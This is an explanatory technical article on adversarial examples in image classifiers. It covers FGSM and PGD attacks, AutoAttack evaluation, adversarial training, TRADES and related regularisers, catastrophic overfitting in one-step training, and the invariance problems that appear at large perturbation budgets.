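# Adversarial training versus confidence penalties along adversarial directions: large perturbations, clean accuracy and unfamiliar inputs

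## Classifiers, confidence and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still label it correctly. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered pictures during training and teaches the model to give them their original labels. A smaller family of methods generates pictures in much the same way but teaches the model to be less confident in its predictions on them. The main ones are RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions, 2022) and CCAT (Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training, 2020).

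Both approaches rest on the same few pieces of mathematics, starting with how a classifier arrives at a probability.

### From scores to probabilities

For every class on its list, the network computes a raw score, which practitioners call a logit. Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and a photo of a cat for which the scores are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

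pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.844. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the answer at "cat" but raises the confidence above 0.999999. A model can therefore become far more confident without changing any of its decisions, which causes problems for the attacks discussed later.

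Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss on the cat photo is 0.170, using natural logarithms. If the true label had been truck, the loss for the same prediction would have been 3.170. The loss is zero only when the network gives the true label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the unmodified training examples.

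Predictive entropy measures something else, namely how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) · log p(y | x), summed over all classes y

The entropy of the prediction for the cat photo is 0.524. Entropy is lowest, at 0, when one class has all the probability. For three classes, it is highest, at log 3 (about 1.099), when each has a third. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a prediction can have low entropy and be wrong. Unlike confidence, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

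### The adversarial direction

During training, software works out how the loss would change if each weight in the network changed a little. Carried one layer further back, the same calculation gives the change in the loss for a small change in each colour value of the picture. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, a list of numbers as long as the picture's own list of colour values. Where an entry is positive, raising that value raises the loss; where it is negative, lowering the value does. For a small change δ,

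L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y)

so the change that hurts most, for its size, is the one that lines up best with the gradient. That is the adversarial direction.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a change too small to see can matter so much because its effects add up across many input values. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n input values and that the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.1 and the shift is 3% of the brightness range, the score moves by more than 9, compared with the cat's lead of 2 over the dog. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by less than 0.2. Neural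 networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. As evidence, they pointed to the success of an attack based on this reasoning, which needs little computation.

### Norms and budgets

Researchers mostly use one of two norms to define a "small" change. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm a change may have.

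Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which developers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value at once by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A pixel with a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. An L2 budget is shared among all the values. On a 32 × 32 picture, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every value, or half the full range to one value and none to the rest.

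*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defences, set the perturbation budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but in 100 classes. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016).

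The leaderboard's budgets follow thresholds that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same within them. For example, an image of a cat with noise of size 8/255 still shows a cat, but the definition of a norm doesn't guarantee this at 80/255.

### One step, or many

Within an L∞ budget, the best use of the gradient is to spend the whole allowance on every colour value and take only the sign from the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced:

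x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack used a large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are close to pure black and white. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%, and the average probability on the wrong labels was 96.6%. The confidence figures matter as much as the error rates because low confidence might have warned a user of the mistakes.

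FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point, which describes the loss well only nearby. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method's purpose was speed, and it makes no attempt to find the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

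Here η is the size of one step, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget if the step left it. In the earlier example, a step that took the red value from 126 to 131 would end at 128. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, rescaled to length 1, so the adversarial direction depends somewhat on the choice of norm. Attackers commonly run PGD several times, each from a random starting point inside the budget.

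Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's starting point matters. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss than PGD does.

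That conjecture turned out to be too generous to PGD as people actually ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the model gives the true label a probability very close to 1, every term in the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and rounding makes many of them exactly zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, although the image may be very close to a decision boundary. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, an improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while a broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change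 the model's decisions, was enough to make PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

One-step tests can be even more misleading. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in models trained only against one-step attacks. The model's accuracy under FGSM can rise above its accuracy on clean images while its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero.

### Measuring robustness

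Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore report accuracy under the attacks they tried, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack can only lower it. In the leaderboard of Croce, Andriushchenko and their co-authors, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% under attack at 8/255.

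The leaderboard's attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune anything by hand. It consists of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when someone rescales the scores;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients.

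An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models with deterministic predictions. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark. On well-built defences, it now lowers accuracy only slightly more than a long run of PGD does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet models at a budget of 4/255. The weakest, a ResNet-101, scores 71.0% on clean images, 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest, a Swin-L, scores 79.7%, 63.9% and 62.3% on the same three tests.

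A defence can happen to block a fixed set of attacks and no others, so researchers also ask for an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the perturbation budget. For example, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network whose inventors had replaced its usual activation function with a discontinuous one, so that tiny input changes caused large jumps inside the network and made the gradients useless. The inventors reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and when the leaderboard's team restarted the random search thirty times instead of once, it fell to 7.40%.

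Tramèr and colleagues broke this defence and twelve others from leading conferences. The inventors of almost all thirteen had already run their own adaptive evaluations, often reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. In the later conference version of that paper, an ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of the defences taken from real research code, so the view of Tramèr's group that nobody could automate this kind of work is no longer quite true. Given this record, a fair test of a model trained to be unsure along one kind of gradient has to include attacks that search for confident mistakes elsewhere.

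### The same label, or less confidence

A developer who moves the cat photo along the adversarial direction and trains on the result has to choose a target for it. Adversarial training sets the target at probability 1 for "cat", as for the original photo. RCAD, introduced by Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) in *Adversarial Unlearning*, instead pushes the prediction towards a third each for cat, dog and truck. It does this about ten times as far from the original photo as adversarial training does, where the picture no longer looks much like the original. The two rules contradict each other only if they apply at the same distance. Should the model repeat the original label at a perturbed input or become unsure, and does the answer depend on how far the input has moved?

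## Adversarial training: the same label throughout a small region

Adversarial training takes the simpler approach of teaching the model to give the original label to every picture within the perturbation budget. Nobody can train on all of those pictures, so the developer trains on the worst one that an attack can find, because a model that gets the worst one right also gets the others right.

### The min-max objective

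Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep this worst loss low. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to standard training. The objective also defines success without reference to any particular attack. If the worst loss for a photo is below log 2 (0.693), the true label has probability above one half throughout the region, so no allowed change can alter the predicted label.

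For a neural network, neither problem has an exact solution that anyone can compute, so the software approximates both. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. The software draws a batch of, say, 128 photos with their labels.
2. It holds the weights fixed and attacks each photo. Mądry and colleagues used PGD from a random starting point, with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.
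3. It runs the attacked photos through the network and computes the cross-entropy loss against the original labels.
4. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked photos as ordinary inputs, and moves the weights a little way against it.

The next time the same cat photo comes up, the network's weights have changed, so the software computes a new attack on it. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times on each photo. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so a training step takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

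Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after standard training and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under attack to 45.8%. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the task under standard training sometimes predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

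### Why the gradient at one bad point suffices

The fourth step leaves something out. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so moving the weights also moves the worst perturbation, and the gradient ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967 about functions defined as a maximum, justifies the omission under certain conditions. Write φ(θ) for the worst loss and δ* for the perturbation that attains it. If δ* is the only such perturbation and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then

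∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ; x + δ*, y)

A toy loss with one weight θ, L = θδ − δ²/2, shows why. The attacker's best δ is θ, so the worst loss is θ²/2. Raising θ from 1 to 1.01 raises the worst loss by 0.01005. Of this, 0.01 is the change in the loss at the old δ, and only 0.00005 comes from the attacker's readjustment. Because the old δ was already the best choice at θ = 1, moving it slightly gains the attacker almost nothing.

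Real networks don't meet the conditions, because most contain units whose slope jumps at zero, and PGD finds only approximate, local maxima. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem may give a useless direction for updating the weights. Mądry and colleagues knew of both difficulties, but argued that a step still makes progress against the particular adversarial example found. They also observed that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

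The theory also contained a mistake. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from Danskin's theorem. The corollary can fail when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose that a network has two weights and that the loss gradients at two tied perturbations are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size t against the first gradient lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 5t but raises it at the second by 3t, so the worst loss rises however small the step is. A small step along (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

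Latorre and colleagues built an algorithm that looks for such shared directions, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. However, PGD training still did better on networks with the usual components, and they said current theory could not explain why. The case for using a single bad point therefore rests mostly on experimental results.

### Keeping the clean photo in the loss

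The min-max objective has no separate term for the unmodified photo. Goodfellow and colleagues had included one in their earlier version, which gives half the weight to the clean photo and half to its FGSM counterpart:

½ · L(x, y) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y)

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network with a different stopping rule reached about 0.78%. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates on FGSM images of 86.2% and 90.4%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the 17.9% figure makes the network look more robust than it is. The network was also confident in its remaining mistakes, at 81.4% on average. This isn't surprising, because both halves of the loss are lowest when the network assigns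 probability 1 to the original label.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, kept the clean term but changed the target for the attacked photo. Their method, TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's full list of probabilities for x. The first term compares the clean prediction with the label. The second compares the prediction on the attacked photo with the model's own prediction on the clean one. The idea comes from splitting the robust error into two parts: the inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. The first term deals with the former and the second term with the latter.

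Suppose an attack changes the cat photo's probabilities from their clean values of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Adversarial training computes a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693 and pushes the probability of "cat" towards 1, while TRADES pushes it towards the clean value of 0.844. The cross-entropy between the clean and adversarial predictions is 0.786. If the clean prediction stays fixed, the cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the two predictions match, where it equals the clean prediction's entropy of 0.524.

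If a photo is hard and the model gives its label a probability of only 0.5, TRADES trains the model to give 0.5 nearby as well, whereas adversarial training pushes the nearby probability towards 1. If the clean prediction is wrong, the second term helps to keep it wrong, and only the first term corrects it. Since the second term doesn't use the label, a developer can also apply it to unlabelled photos. At the clean photo the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues start the PGD attack from the photo plus a tiny amount of random noise.

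The factor 1/λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a value of 0.1 gave 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A value of 5 lowered clean accuracy to 81.72% and raised accuracy under attack to 50.64%.

With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean photos and 56.61% under the same attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's accuracy under attack only to 56.43%. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older method that adds a loss on the clean photo to a loss on the adversarial one, using the true label in both. It reached 85.25% on clean photos and 45.89% under attack, which suggests that TRADES's gain came from changing the target in the adversarial term, not from keeping the clean photo.

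### A linear example

A classifier with two input values is small enough to solve by hand. Let its score be w · x with weights w = (0.8, 0.6), and let it answer "positive" when the score is above zero. The input x = (1, 0.5) belongs to the positive class. Its score, which is also its margin, is

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 lowers both inputs by the full amount, to (0.9, 0.4), which reduces the margin by 0.14 to 0.96. This reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.6). It doesn't depend on the input, so the reduction is the same for every positive example. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 would move the input to (0.92, 0.44), reducing the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, 0.1 × 1.

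Because one step finds the exact worst point for a linear model, the inner maximum disappears from the formula. For a positive example, the adversarial loss is

log(1 + exp(−(w · x − ε‖w‖₁)))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, the attack raises the loss from 0.287 to 0.324.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Adversarial training puts ‖w‖₁ inside the loss function, where it has less effect as the margin grows. If training multiplied both weights by ten, the weight decay penalty would be ten times as large. The adversarial loss would instead drop from 0.324 to about 0.00007, although the attacker would still need the same perturbation size, about 0.79, to change the answer. A low adversarial loss can therefore come partly from higher confidence, as well as from a more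 distant boundary.

### The link to gradient penalties

A similar calculation works approximately for a neural network. By the first-order approximation behind FGSM, a small change δ raises the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL(x, y). With the FGSM step as δ, each colour value contributes ε times the absolute value of its entry in the gradient. Adding up the contributions gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

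To first order, adversarial training is standard training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. With an L2 budget, the penalty is on the gradient's Euclidean length. In the linear example, the gradient is −0.250 × (0.8, 0.6), so the formula predicts that the attack will raise the loss by 0.1 × 0.350 = 0.035, close to the true increase of 0.037.

The approximation is much worse for deep networks at the usual budgets. Zhang and colleagues tested a published defence that penalises the input gradient. It kept a clean accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10 but scored 0% under 20 steps of PGD. Standard training gave almost the same clean accuracy, 95.29%, so the penalty may have been too weak. More generally, a network's loss can be flat at the photo and steep two colour levels away, so training has to use information from points further from the photo to control the loss across the whole region.

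### Penalties along adversarial directions

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) does this without labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it for data in which only some examples have labels. The same group set out the method more fully two years later, in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). For each input, labelled or not, VAT looks for the change r, up to an L2 length of ε, that moves the model's prediction furthest from its current one. It then adds a penalty for the difference:

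D[ p(y | x), p(y | x + r) ]

D measures the distance between two probability distributions. It is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal. The method is called "virtual" because the current prediction serves as the label.

The gradient of D at r = 0 can't be used to find r, because D is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Close to the photo, D is approximately ½ · rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, so the most damaging direction is the one in which H stretches a vector most. VAT approximates this direction by power iteration, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales the result and repeats if necessary. This doesn't require computing H in full, and the whole method takes at most three times as much computation as standard training.

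VAT and TRADES have almost the same structure, since both add a clean loss to a term that ties the perturbed prediction to the clean one. Miyato and colleagues designed VAT to improve accuracy on ordinary test data when few labels are available, so a quick estimate of the adversarial direction was enough. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES to resist an attacker and ran PGD for ten steps.

Curvature regularisation (CURE) goes back to work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2018, which Teymourian and colleagues trace to an observed relation between curvature and robustness. It penalises changes in the input gradient. The software takes a short step h along a unit vector z, which points in the direction of the gradient's signs, and adds to the loss a multiple of

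‖∇ₓL(x + hz, y) − ∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

If this penalty is zero, the loss rises in a straight line along z. In the linear example, the gradient's length is 0.250 at the original input and 0.277 at the attacked one, so the penalty is only about 0.0007.

The term alone would allow the loss to have a steep slope, as long as the slope was straight. Ordinary training prevents this, at least on the training photos, because the input gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right label. CURE then extends this small gradient to the area around each photo.

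Local linearity regularisation (LLR) measures the largest error that the first-order approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) − δ · ∇ₓL(x, y) |

It penalises γ together with the slope |δ · ∇ₓL| at the point where the error is largest. The reason for the pair follows from the definition, since for any δ in the region

| L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) | ≤ | δ · ∇ₓL(x, y) | + γ

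If both terms on the right are small for every allowed δ, the loss can't change much. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, that probability can't change much either.

VAT, CURE and LLR add penalties along adversarial directions, but their effect is similar to that of adversarial training, not to that of the confidence penalties in RCAD and CCAT. The clean loss trains the model to label the photo "cat" with high confidence, and the penalty discourages it from becoming less confident nearby.

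### When one-step training collapses

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the repeated attack steps, so developers have long tried to use only one. FGSM needs a single extra pass, but it relies on the first-order approximation, which training can make inaccurate. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it correctly classified 95.1% of new FGSM images and 90.3% of clean ones, but 0.0% of images attacked with seven steps of PGD. Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

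Teymourian and colleagues tested such a model at different distances along the FGSM direction. Its accuracy was high at 6/255, close to where its training images had been, but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model had learned to give the right label near the end of the step but no longer gave it partway there, so an attack that takes smaller steps finds images the model misclassifies.

The collapse is fast. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% during one pass through the training data. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights much more often, and found that accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same batches, the cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction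 fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack ended up at right angles to the stronger one.

Training doesn't repair the damage because the loss has almost no slope for gradient descent to follow back to robust weights. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured loss and robustness on the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while the model lost 69–77% of its robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, in which the model learns to respond to the attack's pattern as a trigger, like the secret mark that activates a planted backdoor. The two accounts may be compatible, since Pan's describes how the weights move and the other describes what the model learns.

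There are now many remedies. Some researchers start FGSM from a random point or add a penalty that keeps the gradient steady. Teymourian and colleagues randomly vary the step length for each colour value, so that the model can't specialise in one distance. They also found that the angle between two gradients the software already computes began to widen about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated, which provides an early warning with almost no extra computation. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best.

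*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast adversarial training methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 7,027 seconds. LIET, one of the best fast methods, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds.

Other methods were less dependable. ELLE, a fast method that encourages local linearity, averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so some runs evidently collapsed. NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.64% and the multi-step method 26.90%.

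Pan's later method scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, in roughly half the time of multi-step training. On small networks at 8/255, one-step training now roughly matches multi-step training in accuracy, but its reliability is less certain. Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets. None of the four runs with resets did, but by Pan's own calculation that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The resets also don't work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

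The objectives in this section differ in how they choose a nearby point, but at that point they all ask for the original label or for little change from the clean photo. RCAD and CCAT have a different target:

| Method | Point used besides the clean photo | Distance from the photo | Target at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | – | – |
| Adversarial training | Worst point found by a multi-step attack (replaces the clean photo) | Up to ε | Original label |
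| Half clean, half adversarial | FGSM point | ε | Original label |
| TRADES | Point where the prediction differs most from the clean one | Up to ε | The model's clean prediction |
| VAT | Point along the direction that changes the prediction most | ε, in L2 | The model's current clean prediction |
| CURE | Point a short way along the adversarial direction | h | Same input gradient as at the photo |
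| LLR | Point where the first-order approximation is worst | Up to ε | Loss close to the first-order prediction, with a small slope |
| RCAD | Point one large step along the input gradient | About ten times as far as in adversarial training | Equal probability for every class |
| CCAT | Point found by an attack within the budget | Up to ε | Original label near the photo, fading to equal probabilities at ε |

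## Large perturbations and when the original label stops being right

The original label is the right target for every image within the perturbation budget only if no allowed change alters what the picture shows. With a large enough budget, an attacker can change a picture of a cat into one that a person would call a dog, and a model that still predicts "cat" is then wrong.

### Three kinds of change

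Some changes are too small for anyone to notice. Others are visible, like grain on an old photograph, but a person would still give the picture the same label. The rest change what the picture shows. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, describe these cases with an "oracle", O(x), which is the label that a person would probably give to picture x. For a given budget, they sort the allowed pictures x′ into two sets:

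- oracle-invariant: O(x′) = O(x)
- oracle-sensitive: O(x′) ≠ O(x)

Changes that nobody notices are always oracle-invariant, while visible changes can be either oracle-invariant or oracle-sensitive. Addepalli and colleagues don't require any particular answer from the model when an altered picture shows nothing that a person could label.

On CIFAR-10, they treat 8/255 as a change that people overlook. At 16/255, some attacked pictures look intact and others look partly like another class. They see no practical value in robustness at 32/255, where many pictures clearly show another class. The limits also depend on a picture's contrast, because a brightness change that alters the outline of a low-contrast object may barely affect a high-contrast one. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with many low-contrast images, they set the limit for unnoticeable changes at 4/255.

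Whether the original label stays right also depends on the network under attack. An attack on a standard network mostly adds what looks like noise, but the same attack on an adversarially trained network tends to add features of another class. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a toy problem in which one strong feature matches the true label 90% of the time and many weak features each match it only slightly better than chance. A standard classifier can exceed 99% accuracy by adding up the weak features, but an attacker can reverse all of them with tiny changes that a person would ignore. To fool a classifier that relies on the strong feature, the attacker has to change that feature, which also changes the label a person would give. So the better adversarial training works, the more likely the attacks it trains on are to make the original label wrong.

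The original label can stop being right even at the usual budget of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled it. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the rest showed no clear object.

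Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would label only about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, which is close to the ceiling they predict for adversarial training with unlimited data. All three people were on the research team, so the exact figures are uncertain. The invalid images make up about 7% of the full test set, so at 8/255 the original label is usually still right. But in one example, an ordinary ten-step training attack made a horse look like a dog, so some wrong labels probably enter training too.

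### Models that are too invariant

A model can also make a mistake by keeping its answer when an attacker has altered the input enough to change its true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020, a separate paper from the study of adaptive attacks) calls such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. It calls ordinary adversarial examples "sensitivity-based", because the model's answer changes while the true label stays the same.

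They argue that no single budget can prevent both. Suppose the smallest change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, and a background change of size 0.4 leaves it a 3. A model trained with a budget of 0.25 may still misclassify the 3 on the new background, while a model that succeeds with a budget of 0.4 must also label the new 5 a "3".

A better measure of distance would solve this if it always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, but finding one is as hard as solving the whole classification problem. With such a measure, you could classify every picture perfectly by storing one example of each class and choosing the nearest.

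Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the test digit towards that match as far as the L∞ budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

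The automated attack succeeded on 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. The handmade changes succeeded on 26% and 88% at the same budgets. A second automated attack, which could change pixels completely but changed only about 26 of them on average, succeeded on 55%.

They then compared the models' answers with people's new labels on the successful images from the automated attacks. At 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images, and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 agreed on none. The same PGD-trained network scored 92% in the usual robustness test at 0.3, which counts the original label as correct. The 33% is only seven of about 21 images, but the other robust models they tested also did worse than the undefended one at both budgets.

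The problem also affects mathematical guarantees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019, not the group behind TRADES) built an MNIST model with a proof that it keeps the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including those that people still gave the original label, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it matched theirs 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but keeping the original label is an error when the change has altered the digit's true label.

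This excessive invariance doesn't reduce accuracy on clean test digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this is because the data contain features that predict the label and are very hard to change, but that people don't use. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Their mathematical version has one feature with values ±½, which determines the true label, and another with values ±1, which agrees with the true label in, say, 99% of the collected examples. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore scores 99% under attack when it is scored against the original labels. But reversing the first feature changes the true label, so the attacker can make the classifier wrong every time when it is scored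 against the true labels. The problem doesn't show up on clean test data, because the two features almost always agree there.

The side effect also extends to larger perturbations than the robustness does. A model trained at 0.3 had only 7% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, while one trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced this vulnerability, but models trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

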